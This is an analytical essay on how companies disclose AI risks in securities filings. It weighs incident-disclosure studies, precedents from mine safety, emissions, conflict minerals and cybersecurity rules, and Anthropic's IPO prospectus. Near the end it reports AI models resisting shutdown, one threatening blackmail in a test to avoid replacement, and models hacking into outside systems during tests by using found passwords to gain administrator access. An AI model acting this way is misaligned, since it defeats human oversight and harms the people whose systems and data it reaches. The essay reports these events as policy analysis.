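Missed fraud incidents are harder to explain this way, because one might expect fraud to damage a platform's business. Companies missed 42 percent of the incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, such as deepfake advertisements on Facebook. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the people deceived bear the losses, and that American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

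A company's size also affects what it discloses. In December 2018 a machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, sending 24 workers to hospital, one in critical condition. Amazon named no AI harm in its 10-Ks before or after the accident. The study covered 150 incidents involving Amazon, and the company had named the type of harm in its filings beforehand in only 8 of them. This may be an example of what Georgiev calls "too big to disclose".

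The share of incidents that companies missed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. It fell because disclosed incidents rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70, while missed incidents stayed at roughly 25 to 35 a quarter. Almost all of the progress was in types of harm that companies had started to list. Companies missed 85 percent of incidents involving demeaning or discriminatory treatment of social groups before 2024 and 3 percent from then on, but the share for social system harms fell only from 99 percent to 96 percent.

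Companies seem to have added these warnings more in response to general alarm about AI than because of anything they had learned from their own systems. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a new type of AI risk. Only 6 percent came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. More than a quarter of the 972 came in the first three months of 2024, when most companies filed their first annual reports covering a full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

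Only one company disclosed the risk type "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" at the end of 2022, while 45 percent did by the third quarter of 2026. This new warning is probably less relevant to catastrophic risk than it looks, because a company can be counted for saying that hackers might use AI to attack it, which many companies fear. The percentage does not show how many developers warned that their own models could help someone build a weapon.

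### How far the result can be trusted

A company that lists many risks will have warned about some incidents by chance. To estimate how many, Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in a given year and compared them with the filings again, repeating this 1,000 times. Companies had actually warned in advance about 62 percent of system failures, compared with 54 percent after shuffling. For social system harms, the figures were 1 percent and 29 percent.

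In this test, companies did only slightly better than chance on system failures, so the high figure is weak evidence that they foresee their own technical problems. They did far worse than chance on social system harms, which suggests that they systematically leave these out. The gap also appears within single companies. Alphabet had warned of 66 percent of its system failures and Microsoft of 60 percent, but neither had warned of any of its social system harms.

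The size of the gap depends on how finely one sorts the harms. Merging the 24 types into seven broad groups lowers the share of social system harms that companies missed from 98 percent to 58 percent. But this grouping counts a warning that a chatbot may give wrong answers as a warning about damage to public information as a whole, which is hard to defend. If a warning about any AI harm counts, companies missed 33 percent of social system harms and 20 percent of system failures. Companies leave out social system harms more often than system failures under each of these methods, but the 98 percent figure holds only for fairly narrow categories.

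Language models did nearly all the sorting. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident and passage, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled samples as a check. Agreement with a human was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 on 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 passages from filings, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human checks are better evidence than the agreement between the models, because two models from the same developer may make the same mistakes.

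The study leaves out private labs, which is a more serious limit for AI safety. The databases link more incidents to OpenAI than to any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, and they link many to Anthropic, which was private throughout the period. Deliberate misuse is also underrepresented. It accounts for 43 percent of all 9,001 incidents but 8 percent of the 1,901. Such incidents were often left out because nobody could say whose AI system the criminals had used. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76 percent of the incidents compared, so the results mostly describe a few large companies.

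The study treats a missed incident as an absence of disclosure, which is not in itself a legal violation, and makes no finding about whether any company broke the law. The legal test is whether a risk is material to the company as a whole, and the study did not measure what any incident cost. Some database entries are unproven allegations. After *Macquarie*, investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over silence alone, even where Item 105 required a warning.

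### How rarely companies report an incident

A warning that chatbots can produce harmful content doesn't tell investors whether a chatbot has done so. In the study by Allmendinger and colleagues, companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 percent. After another 23 incidents, they revised an existing warning to mention the product, technology or harm involved. Tesla, for example, named its Full Self-Driving feature in its risk factors after a fatal crash.

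Meta's response to an incident in April 2026 was more typical. Hackers got its AI support assistant to give them control of other people's Instagram accounts, including the account of the Obama White House. In January, Meta had told investors that its AI work "may introduce additional risks and vulnerabilities". In its quarterly report at the end of April, it changed "may introduce" to "have introduced" and mentioned risks to users of AI agents, but did not acknowledge that hackers had exploited one. The new wording might help Meta defend against a claim that it described a real problem as hypothetical, but investors would not learn about the incident from it.

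Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, focused on the reporting of particular incidents. They fixed their method before running the final analysis, which makes it harder to pick convenient results. They drew 307 incidents from one of the same databases, covering 2019 to 2026 and 21 companies listed in the United States. They then searched each company's 8-Ks, 10-Qs and 10-Ks from the 12 months after each incident.

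| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 (1.3%) |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 (1.0%) |
| General language about the same technology or type of harm | 278 (90.6%) |
| Nothing related | 22 (7.2%) |

The general language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. In the other 194 it matched just one of them, as when a company whose recommendation system had spread false stories warned about recommendation systems but not about misinformation.

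The few incidents that companies disclosed had mostly cost them money or led to legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported about $304 million in charges when it closed a business that had relied on an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million charge for restructuring Cruise after its self-driving cars stopped operating. Companies disclosed none of the 70 incidents in the sample that involved misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 errors by generative AI.

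Severe harm may not have made disclosure much more likely. Companies disclosed 2 of the 42 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla classed as severe and 4 of the 215 with limited harm, counting legal consequences. The study included too few disclosures to reliably detect even a threefold difference, so it is not good evidence that severity is irrelevant. The disclosure rate did not rise over the years studied.

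The main finding is more secure. The researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents with no specific disclosure and found nothing their search had missed. Leaving out the five companies with the most incidents lowered the share of incidents without a specific disclosure only from 97.7 to 92.5 percent. A second reader classified all three legal cases differently, but reclassifying them would barely change the total. The researchers did not look at earnings calls, press releases or company blogs, where companies may have told investors more.

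One would also expect a very low rate of reporting if every company obeyed the law, because securities filings are not meant to record every accident and most of these incidents were small compared with the companies involved. The 8-K item that Strauss and colleagues propose would probably have covered few of them, because it applies only to incidents with a meaningful effect on the business.

British reports support the same conclusion. Jaworski and Sutton had their model flag any passage describing harm that AI had already caused, then checked the results by hand and confirmed real incidents in 4 of 9,821 reports. The separate data are useful because the two American studies share a database and so are not fully independent.

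### Good news on Form 8-K

Companies use Form 8-K to tell investors about AI, but mainly when the news is good. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. They used a small language model, GPT-5 nano, to classify the tone of the 7,440 filings with enough readable text. It classified about two-thirds (4,952) as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral.

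Tone is a crude measure of whether companies hide danger, because a negative filing might report weak sales and a positive one might announce a better safety system. Allmendinger and colleagues provide a more direct measure. They found 9,974 passages about AI in 8-Ks and the equivalent foreign reports, and 231 of them (2.3 percent) disclosed a type of AI risk.

Strauss and colleagues also found that companies filed most of this news under Item 8.01, a voluntary category for events that fit nowhere else. They conclude that companies are unsure where AI events belong or which ones are important enough to report. Companies may also like a category that lets them choose what to announce.

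### Share prices after an incident

Disclosure can discipline companies through the share price only if investors react to it. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk.

This could mean that the warnings worked. Suppose a company's share price falls by 1 percent when it gives a warning and by another 2 percent when an incident follows, while the share price of a similar company that gave no warning falls by 3 percent after a similar incident. Both lose about the same amount, but the first company takes part of the loss earlier, while it still has time to fix the problem.

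The smaller fall in the share price after an incident could also have less encouraging causes. Large companies tend to disclose more risks, and a single incident matters less to them. Or investors may have read so many general warnings that a new incident surprises them less, in which case disclosure would limit the fall without having made the company more careful.

### Why the percentages differ

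The researchers in these studies counted different things, so their results are compatible, even though one could conclude from them that companies disclose AI risks in 83 percent of cases or in 1 percent.

| Study | Percentage of what? | What counts as disclosure? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Conference Board | S&P 500 companies | Naming AI as a material risk | 72% by August 2025, 83% by December |
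| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | All companies filing 10-Ks | An AI term in the risk factors | 43% for 2024 |
| Jaworski and Sutton | UK annual reports | A risk the company attributes to AI | 41.2% in 2025 (4.3% substantive) |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | AI incidents | Naming the same type of harm, before or after | About 50% |
| Chincholikar and Chawla | AI incidents | Describing the incident itself | 1.3% |

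Even the studies that start from incidents give very different figures for general warnings. Chincholikar and Chawla found related general language for 91 percent of incidents when it had to match either the technology or the harm, and for 27 percent when it had to match both. Allmendinger and colleagues report 50 percent, which lies between the two because they required a match on the harm but not the technology. Anyone who quotes one of these figures as the share of AI dangers that companies disclose should also say how close the match had to be.

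### Whether disclosure made AI safer

These researchers studied what companies wrote, and in two cases compared it with incidents that had become public, but none of them measured the safety of AI systems. A company that publishes detailed warnings may be unusually careful, have unusually dangerous products, or simply have cautious lawyers.

Incident counts also cannot show whether warnings make accidents more or less likely. Recorded incidents at these companies rose in the same years as the number of warnings, but people were also using far more AI and journalists were writing more about it, either of which could have raised the count. If recorded incidents had fallen, the reason could have been less press coverage.

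Some companies made their systems safer after an incident. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's facial recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute these changes to pressure from regulators, courts and the press, not to securities filings. They think disclosure may work indirectly, by bringing a risk into the company's risk management, but their data do not show whether this happens.

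Experience with cybersecurity suggests that asking companies for more warnings can make the warnings less informative. Studies that Allmendinger and colleagues cite found that companies that disclosed cyber risks were more likely to suffer breaches later, so the warnings were useful to investors. The connection weakened after the SEC published its guidance in 2011, because companies began to disclose these risks whether or not they were especially exposed to them. Guidance on AI could have the same effect unless regulators asked for facts that differ from one company to another, such as test results.

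Most large companies began to warn about AI around the same time, so researchers lack a good comparison group. Better evidence has to come from natural experiments, such as the rule requiring American mine operators to include their safety records in securities filings.

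## What earlier disclosure rules did to company behaviour

Researchers have used several past disclosure rules as natural experiments. Each made companies report harm to workers, neighbors or people in other countries. In most of the studies the harm fell by 7 to 14 percent, though some companies seem to have moved it to places the rule did not cover.

### Safety records that were already public

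The best evidence about securities filings comes from American mines. Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers SEC-registered companies that operate mines, directly or through subsidiaries. According to the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), these companies must include in their periodic reports specified safety violations, orders and citations, the related penalties and legal actions, and deaths. They must also file a Form 8-K after receiving certain orders from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects mines. These include imminent danger orders, which signal a particularly serious breach.

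Mine operators had to report to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which already published the records on its website, where investors could find them. Any effect of the new rule therefore had to come from putting the records in financial reports.

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other mines. It measured how much each group changed after the rule, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose injuries fell from 100 to 80 at the registered companies' mines and from 100 to 92 at the others. Better equipment or a weaker economy could explain the fall to 92, since either would affect both groups. The rule's estimated effect is the remaining drop from 92 to 80, a 13 percent reduction.

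Researchers found that injuries at mines fell by 13 percent. Safety citations fell by about 11 percent and productivity by 0.9 percent, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. A company could lower its injury count by not recording minor injuries, but federal inspectors write the citations. Fewer inspections would not explain the drop in citations either, because the researchers counted citations per hour of inspection, as the legal scholar Karen Woody notes in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. The drop in productivity also suggests that mines changed how they worked.

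Investors reacted to the filings even though the same facts were on a government website. Mutual funds reduced their ownership of a company more than twice as much when it reported an imminent danger order in an 8-K as when the order appeared only on MSHA's site. Socially responsible funds reacted especially strongly. The median share-price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse with an 8-K. The researchers, quoted by Chicago Booth, call SEC filings the "billboards of the financial community", but investors may not have known about MSHA's data or may have found it hard to interpret.

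The result assumes that both groups of mines would otherwise have changed at the same rate, which may not be true. Congress passed the rule a few months after an explosion in April 2010 killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, which was owned by a listed company. If the disaster frightened other listed owners more than private ones, some of the improvement would have happened without any filing. The reactions of funds and share prices make it likely that the filings mattered too, but do not show how much of the 13 percent the filings caused.

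Woody objects that the rule stretches the concept of materiality too far and imposes costs on registered companies while exempting their competitors. She argues that it cannot fully achieve mine safety unless it applies to every company that mines. This criticism of the policy is fair, although the exemption also gave the researchers their comparison group. An AI rule that covered Anthropic but not OpenAI would have the same flaw.

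Miners are also employees, not third parties. An injury can stop production, raise wages or lead to a compensation claim, so investors have their own reasons to want fewer injuries. The mining study therefore cannot show whether disclosure protects people outside the company. Studies of pollution address that question more directly.

### Carbon emissions in British annual reports

Since 2013, British listed companies have had to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Much of this information was already public, because power stations, steel mills and other large sites in the EU's carbon market reported their emissions to a public register. But readers had to work out which company owned each site and add up the figures.

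*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compares British listed companies with listed companies based in other western European countries from 2009 to 2018. It uses emissions figures that outside auditors had verified both before and after Britain's carbon disclosure rule took effect. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to the others, and their gross margins did not change significantly.

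More than two-thirds of the British companies in the sample had already been publishing some emissions data voluntarily through the Carbon Disclosure Project. Downar and colleagues cite a separate study, Grewal (2021), which found that even companies that already reported voluntarily cut their emissions more after the rule than similar companies elsewhere. Frontier AI labs already publish a good deal about their models' safety, and this finding suggests that a mandatory report in a standard format could still have an effect.

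Companies with many sites, several lines of business and a large share of their emissions abroad improved less. If the same applied to AI, a disclosure rule would change the behaviour of a specialized lab more than that of a conglomerate such as Alphabet or SpaceX.

The British study also has weaknesses. The law introduced other environmental reporting duties at the same time, and Downar and colleagues cannot rule out that these contributed. They had no data on sites outside Europe, so they also cannot rule out that companies moved emissions outside Europe, though they cite research that found no sign of this. A company could also have shut its own generator and bought electricity, which would have shifted the emissions to another company.

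### Harm that moves to where nobody has to report it

An American program shows more clearly how companies can shift harm to where they don't have to disclose it. Since 2010, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required facilities that emit more than 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year to report their emissions, which it publishes. Facilities that emit less are exempt.

In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (2021), Yang, Muller and Liang found that power plants covered by a mandatory emissions disclosure program cut their emission rates by 7 percent relative to exempt plants. But emissions rose by at least 25 percent at some small exempt plants, according to NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021). In the later journal version of their paper, Yang, Muller and Liang found no reduction across whole companies. Companies that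 owned both kinds of plant had shifted emissions from reporting plants to exempt ones, which improved their public records without reducing their total emissions.

This shifting also biases the comparison. If a company moves pollution from a covered plant to an exempt one, pollution falls at the first and rises at the second, so the gap between them exaggerates the rule's effect.

Researchers disagree about how much the program achieved overall. Tomar (2019), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, studied thousands of industrial facilities and found that they cut emissions by 7.9 percent after the data became public. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that companies in the program reduced emissions relative to their size but not in total. *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions*, a 2026 conference paper on rules in 45 countries, likewise reports a 7.5 percent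 fall in emission intensity, which can fall even as a growing company's total emissions rise.

Tomar also studied why facilities changed. Measuring emissions without publishing them seems to have had no effect. Once the figures were public, managers could compare their facilities with similar ones, and they seem to have acted on the comparison partly because they feared future legislation. If so, the same rule would have less effect when companies expect regulation to loosen. A proposed federal rule would effectively end the reporting program, according to Barrett, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data*.

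AI developers could shift risk in similar ways. If a rule required safety figures only for publicly released models, a company could run its riskiest model internally, where it might still escape control or leak. If the rule covered only models trained with computing power above a set limit, the company could stay just under it. A rule that counted everything a company builds or runs would leave fewer gaps, though the company could still pass risky work to a private partner.

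### Conflict minerals and the armed groups in Congo

The conflict minerals rule, which survived a First Amendment challenge mostly intact, acted least directly on the harm it was meant to reduce. It relied on a series of steps, any of which could have failed. A phone maker in California, for example, would report on the metal in its products. If readers disliked what they learned, the company would buy from other smelters, and armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo would lose income and fight less.

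There is good evidence that companies changed what they bought. *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) examined the smelters that companies named in their filings. More SEC-registered companies bought from a smelter after auditors certified it as free of minerals that finance armed groups. Companies were also more likely to switch to responsible suppliers when people downloaded their conflict minerals reports more often, which suggests that they were concerned about their reputation.

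Whether violence fell is much less certain. Baik and colleagues divided Africa into squares 55 kilometers on a side and counted conflicts in each from 2010 to 2019, for 103,240 observations. They compared mining areas with other areas, both inside and outside the ten countries the rule covers, before and after companies began filing in 2014. Conflicts in the covered countries' mining areas fell by about 35 percent relative to other areas.

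The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Conflict Minerals* (2024), it analyzed monthly data on eastern Congo from July 2004 to December 2022 and found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence there. It also found that the rule probably had no effect in neighboring countries. The SEC disputed some of these findings and the methods used, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change its results.

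Differences between the two studies could explain some of the disagreement. The 35 percent figure comes from areas with large industrial mines across ten countries, while GAO concentrated on eastern Congo and its small informal mines. GAO's data also run three years longer and include part of the armed group M23's renewed rebellion, which began in late 2021. Violence in eastern Congo has many causes, and the experts GAO interviewed did not expect a disclosure rule to reduce it much on its own.

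The studies agree more closely about gold. GAO found that violence spread to areas with small gold mines. Looking only at eastern Congo, Baik and colleagues found that conflicts decreased where tin, tantalum and tungsten mines were common, with weak evidence of an increase where gold mines were common. Gold is easier to smuggle and harder to trace, and much of it goes to jewelry markets in the Middle East and Asia that the rule does not cover. This gave armed groups good reason to move to gold-mining areas.

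GAO estimates that 62 percent of the companies that investigated their supply chains for their 2023 filings still could not determine where their minerals came from. An AI company that builds on another developer's model could have similar trouble if it had to report how that model was trained or tested.

### Fracking and the people who live nearby

Several American states have required companies to publish information about individual wells that use hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which pumps fluid underground to release oil or gas. The states wrote these rules for the public, not for investors. In *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2024) studied whether the rules made nearby water cleaner.

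The study used water-quality measurements of certain salts, a known sign of fracking, rather than companies' own reports. It found that fracking's effect on rivers and streams fell by 9 to 14 percent after the disclosure rules. Most of the change came from less pollution where fracking continued, and companies spilled less wastewater. The amount of fracking did not fall significantly, so the improvement does not seem to have come simply from companies leaving.

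The improvement was greatest in places with stronger local media, more civic activism and more protests, according to a 2025 summary of the study. The disclosures gave local campaigners facts about particular wells, and Bonetti and colleagues conclude that the resulting pressure led companies to change their practices.

This is the best evidence that disclosure can protect third parties, because people who live near a well may not own shares in the company that drilled it. But they know where the well is, and they can test the water, talk to each other and pressure local officials. People harmed by an AI model may live anywhere and often do not know which model was involved.

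### Investors and the public as readers

Rules aimed at the public and rules aimed at investors produced effects of similar size.

| Rule | Where the information appears | Measured effect | Evidence of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety | SEC filings | Injuries down 13%, citations down about 11% | Funds reduced holdings and share prices fell |
| British carbon reporting | Annual reports | Emissions down about 8% | Source of pressure not isolated |
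| US greenhouse gas program | EPA's public data | Plants' emission rates down 7%, no reduction across whole companies | Comparison with peers, fear of legislation |
| Conflict minerals | SEC filings | More purchases from certified smelters, disputed effect on violence | Stronger response when more people downloaded reports |
| Fracking | Public records on individual wells | Effect on water down 9–14% | Local media and activists |

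The percentages measure different harms, so we cannot compare them to determine which audience is more effective. The two audiences may reinforce each other. The EPA publishes its data for everyone, yet plants owned by publicly traded companies responded more strongly. Journalists and campaigners can also read SEC filings.

A rule aimed at informing the public has a clear advantage for AI because it can cover a private lab such as OpenAI. The fracking rules, for example, applied to wells regardless of who owned the drilling company.

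All five rules specified which facts companies had to publish, such as deaths, carbon emissions or smelters, whereas Items 105 and 303 leave managers to decide which information about AI is material. The studies therefore support requiring specific facts, such as the regular test results that Tomei and colleagues propose, much more than they support the SEC's present approach. The SEC's early cybersecurity policy, which also relied on materiality, is closer to the current requirements for AI.

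### What happened with cybersecurity

Companies' warnings about hacking became less useful for predicting later breaches after the SEC's 2011 guidance. *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors* (Li, No and Wang, 2018) found that the link between giving a warning and later reporting an incident was no longer statistically significant.

An example with invented numbers shows how a warning can lose its value even if no company's security changes. Suppose that 10 of 100 companies warn investors about hacking, and hackers later breach 4 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90. The chance of a breach is then 40 percent for companies that warned and 10 percent for those that didn't. After the guidance, 90 companies warn, and hackers breach 12 of them and 1 of the other 10. The total is still 13 breaches, but the chance is now about 13 percent with a warning and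 10 percent without one, so an investor learns almost nothing from the warning.

The length of a company's cybersecurity warnings was also related to later incidents, so readers may still learn something from how much a company says. The study measured how well the warnings predicted incidents, so it does not show whether the guidance improved security or whether writing the warnings made companies more careful.

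By 2018 warnings about hacking had become common, but the SEC itself was dissatisfied. In new guidance, it told companies that they also had to provide timely information about material incidents, according to Orrick's *SEC Commissioners Provide Guidance on Cybersecurity Disclosures After Wave of Record Incidents* (2018). Five years later it adopted binding rules, including the four-day incident report that Strauss and colleagues want to copy for AI.

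Early experience with the 2023 rules shows that companies can also report too much. Some used the new 8-K item for incidents they had not found to be material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, encouraged them to report such incidents under the voluntary Item 8.01 instead, so that investors would not mistake them for material ones. This evidence is about reporting and does not show whether companies protected their systems any better.

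It would be hard to measure whether the cybersecurity disclosure rules improved companies' security. The rules reached almost all reporting companies within a few months, so the main comparison group is private companies, which do not file such reports. A duty to report also brings more breaches to light, so security could appear to get worse as it improved. Strauss and colleagues believe that the rules have worked, but a count of filings cannot establish this. Researchers would need a measure of security that does not depend on the companies' own reports, like the salt measurements used to study fracking.

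### Which AI harms are like mine injuries

Downar and colleagues cite a review by Hombach and Sellhorn (2019) that lists conditions a reporting rule must meet to change conduct. The reporting standards must be precise and the rule enforceable. The reports must make something more visible and matter to the company's value. Managers must also be able to improve the reported figure and have a reason to do so.

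Crashes of self-driving cars meet these conditions well. They are countable and fairly frequent, police and regulators can investigate them, and the operator can change its software. A rule modeled on the one for mines could require companies to repeat in their 10-Ks what regulators have reported about crashes, recalls and permit suspensions. It might well reduce crashes for much the same reasons that the mining rule reduced injuries.

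Biased decisions about loans or job applicants are also fairly similar to the mine case, because an outsider can compare error rates between groups. Some direct evidence comes from a study, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, in which AI providers narrowed gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made the gaps public. No law required that disclosure, but it worked similarly, by publishing a figure that the companies could improve but did not control.

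Harmful chatbot answers are more like carbon emissions in that they are numerous and countable, but labs would first have to agree on which answers are harmful. Regulators would also have to choose whether labs report a rate or a total. If a lab lowered its rate from 8 to 7 harmful answers per 10,000 while its traffic grew from 50 million to 100 million answers a day, its total would rise from 40,000 harmful answers a day to 70,000.

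| AI harm | Can people count it? | Can outsiders check it? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving crashes | Yes | Yes | Mine injuries |
| Biased decisions | Usually, with access to the system | Often | Mine citations |
| Harmful chatbot answers | Yes, with an agreed definition | Partly | Carbon emissions |
| Damage to public information | No agreed measure | Rarely | None of these rules |
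| Catastrophe | Too rare | Only through tests and near misses | None of these rules |

Carbon emissions fell after companies had to disclose them, although Downar and colleagues had doubted that disclosure would work for a harm spread so thinly over the world that nobody in particular has a strong reason to complain. Damage to public information is similarly diffuse, but carbon has an agreed unit and a market price, and many investors already cared about it. Without an agreed unit, a company cannot show that it has improved, and readers cannot tell which companies are worst.

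Disclosure's effect on catastrophes is harder to measure because they are so rare. If a group of mines has about 1,000 injuries a year, chance alone typically moves the total by about 3 percent, so a 13 percent fall is easy to detect. If five AI labs each had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, there would be a 61 percent chance of ten years without one. If disclosure reduced the risk by 13 percent, as it seems to have reduced injuries at mines, that chance would rise to 65 percent. Researchers could therefore learn almost nothing about whether the rule had worked from ten years without a catastrophe.

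The rule could still be worth having. For the lab in the earlier example, with $100 billion of expected harm, a 13 percent reduction would be worth $13 billion, far more than it costs to prepare a filing. But nobody could use the accident record to demonstrate the benefit, which would be a problem for a government that had to prove it in court.

There are also too few frontier labs for a good comparison. Christensen and colleagues studied 151 registered mine owners. Anthropic is now public and OpenAI is still private, but if one had a better safety record than the other over the next five years, the reason could be its staff, models, customers or luck rather than disclosure rules.

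Regulators could instead require labs to disclose events that are more common than catastrophes and may precede them, such as failed safety tests, attempts by a model to evade its controls, and thefts or near-thefts of model files. Mine safety citations are similar, since an inspector can issue one before anyone is hurt. But the inspector decides whether to issue a citation, and a mine owner cannot get fewer by choosing an easier inspection. A lab that designs its own tests can improve its published results by making the tests easier or skipping the ones it expects to fail.

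The incident reports that California's and New York's AI laws require could eventually become something like MSHA's records. However, New York's are confidential, and in both states the developer initially decides what to report. Until someone outside the labs inspects their models and publishes the results, there will be no independent safety record that a securities rule could require companies to disclose to investors.

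## Anthropic's prospectus as a test case

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic became the first stand-alone American frontier lab to publish a registration statement for a public offering. Investors who buy in the offering can sue over a material misstatement in the filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The best way to judge what securities law led Anthropic to disclose is to compare the filing with what the company had already published voluntarily.

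### The length of the warnings

*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that the risk factors make up about 30 percent of the document. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares technology companies and finds that Anthropic's 69,800 words of risk factors are more than four times the 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing.

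Length is a poor measure of danger, though. The second-longest section in that comparison, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers, a technology few people fear will escape human control. Jay Ritter, an academic expert on public offerings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Their lawyers have good reason to be thorough, since investors find it harder to sue over a danger they were warned about.

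Many of Anthropic's warnings could come from any fast-growing technology company. Anthropic might lose key staff or fail to secure enough computing power, and it depends on a small number of customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft. Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, found much of it repetitive and pro forma.

### How Anthropic worded the extinction warning

In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the offering's lawyers would handle a risk factor about the end of civilization. Anthropic's risk factor begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The concerns are that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

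Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and only in the passive voice. He thinks the company wanted to sound as normal as possible, and so played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

The wording supports him, because Anthropic told investors that some people, including some of its own staff, are worried, but did not give its own view or a probability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An investor who read only the risk factor would not guess this. But Item 105 does not require a probability, and a lawyer would hesitate to put an unverifiable number in a prospectus.

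An extinction warning is also of little use to someone choosing between investments. An investor who fears that Anthropic will lose a lawsuit can buy shares in a supermarket chain instead, but switching doesn't help against extinction, which would make those shares worthless too. Financial materiality therefore works badly as a test for disclosing extinction risk, even though it is the largest danger.

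Smaller disasters matter more to an investor deciding whether to buy, because the investor could avoid some of the loss by owning something else. Anthropic warned, for instance, that a serious accident at any frontier lab could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business.

### Old news, new facts and general warnings

Mowshowitz describes much of the prospectus as Anthropic "playing the hits", and the most startling safety disclosures were mostly old. Anthropic told investors that AI models, including its own, had shown behavior resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. It had already reported such behavior in May 2025 in Claude Opus 4's system card, a technical report on the model's abilities and safety tests. In a fictional test scenario, the model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced.

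Anthropic also disclosed that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. The company had tightened its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give such help. The prospectus's wording is firmer, but the concern was more than a year old. Attempts at misuse were public too, since the company disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked efforts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

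The disclosure that sounds most newsworthy is that four Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that in one case, a model found a password and used it to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information.

At least part of this was probably public already. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) appeared almost eight weeks before the filing. ABC News also reported Anthropic's statement that its models hacked three organizations during tests. Four models could have broken into three organizations, so the difference in numbers doesn't show that Anthropic told investors about an additional incident. The prospectus may have added details, but it is not good evidence that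 securities law forced Anthropic to disclose a hidden accident.

The clearest new facts in the prospectus are financial. Anthropic disclosed computing commitments that Mills puts at $750 billion. Some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand for its products, and failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. Jia expected a lab's first prospectus to reveal contract terms of this kind, which Anthropic did not have to publish while it was private.

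Such terms also matter for safety. Suppose a lab owes its suppliers at least $10 billion a quarter and discovers a fault in a new model that would take three months to fix. It has to pay the $10 billion even if it delays the release. A lab that could reduce its computing bill during the delay would find it much easier to wait. Outsiders may therefore learn more about how freely a lab can slow down from its supply contracts than from its warnings about catastrophe.

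In the prospectus, Anthropic also gives investors a commercial reason for one of the most worrying lines of AI research. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. Elsewhere, Anthropic warns that its models' abilities may improve faster than it can develop and test safety measures for them. Safety researchers had described this tension for years, but here the company itself presented it to prospective shareholders as part of its business.

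The rest of Anthropic's safety content consists of general warnings that AI could spread dangerous misinformation, help authoritarian governments watch their citizens, and concentrate power and wealth. These warnings are broader than those in most filings. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies rarely disclose social harms of this kind.

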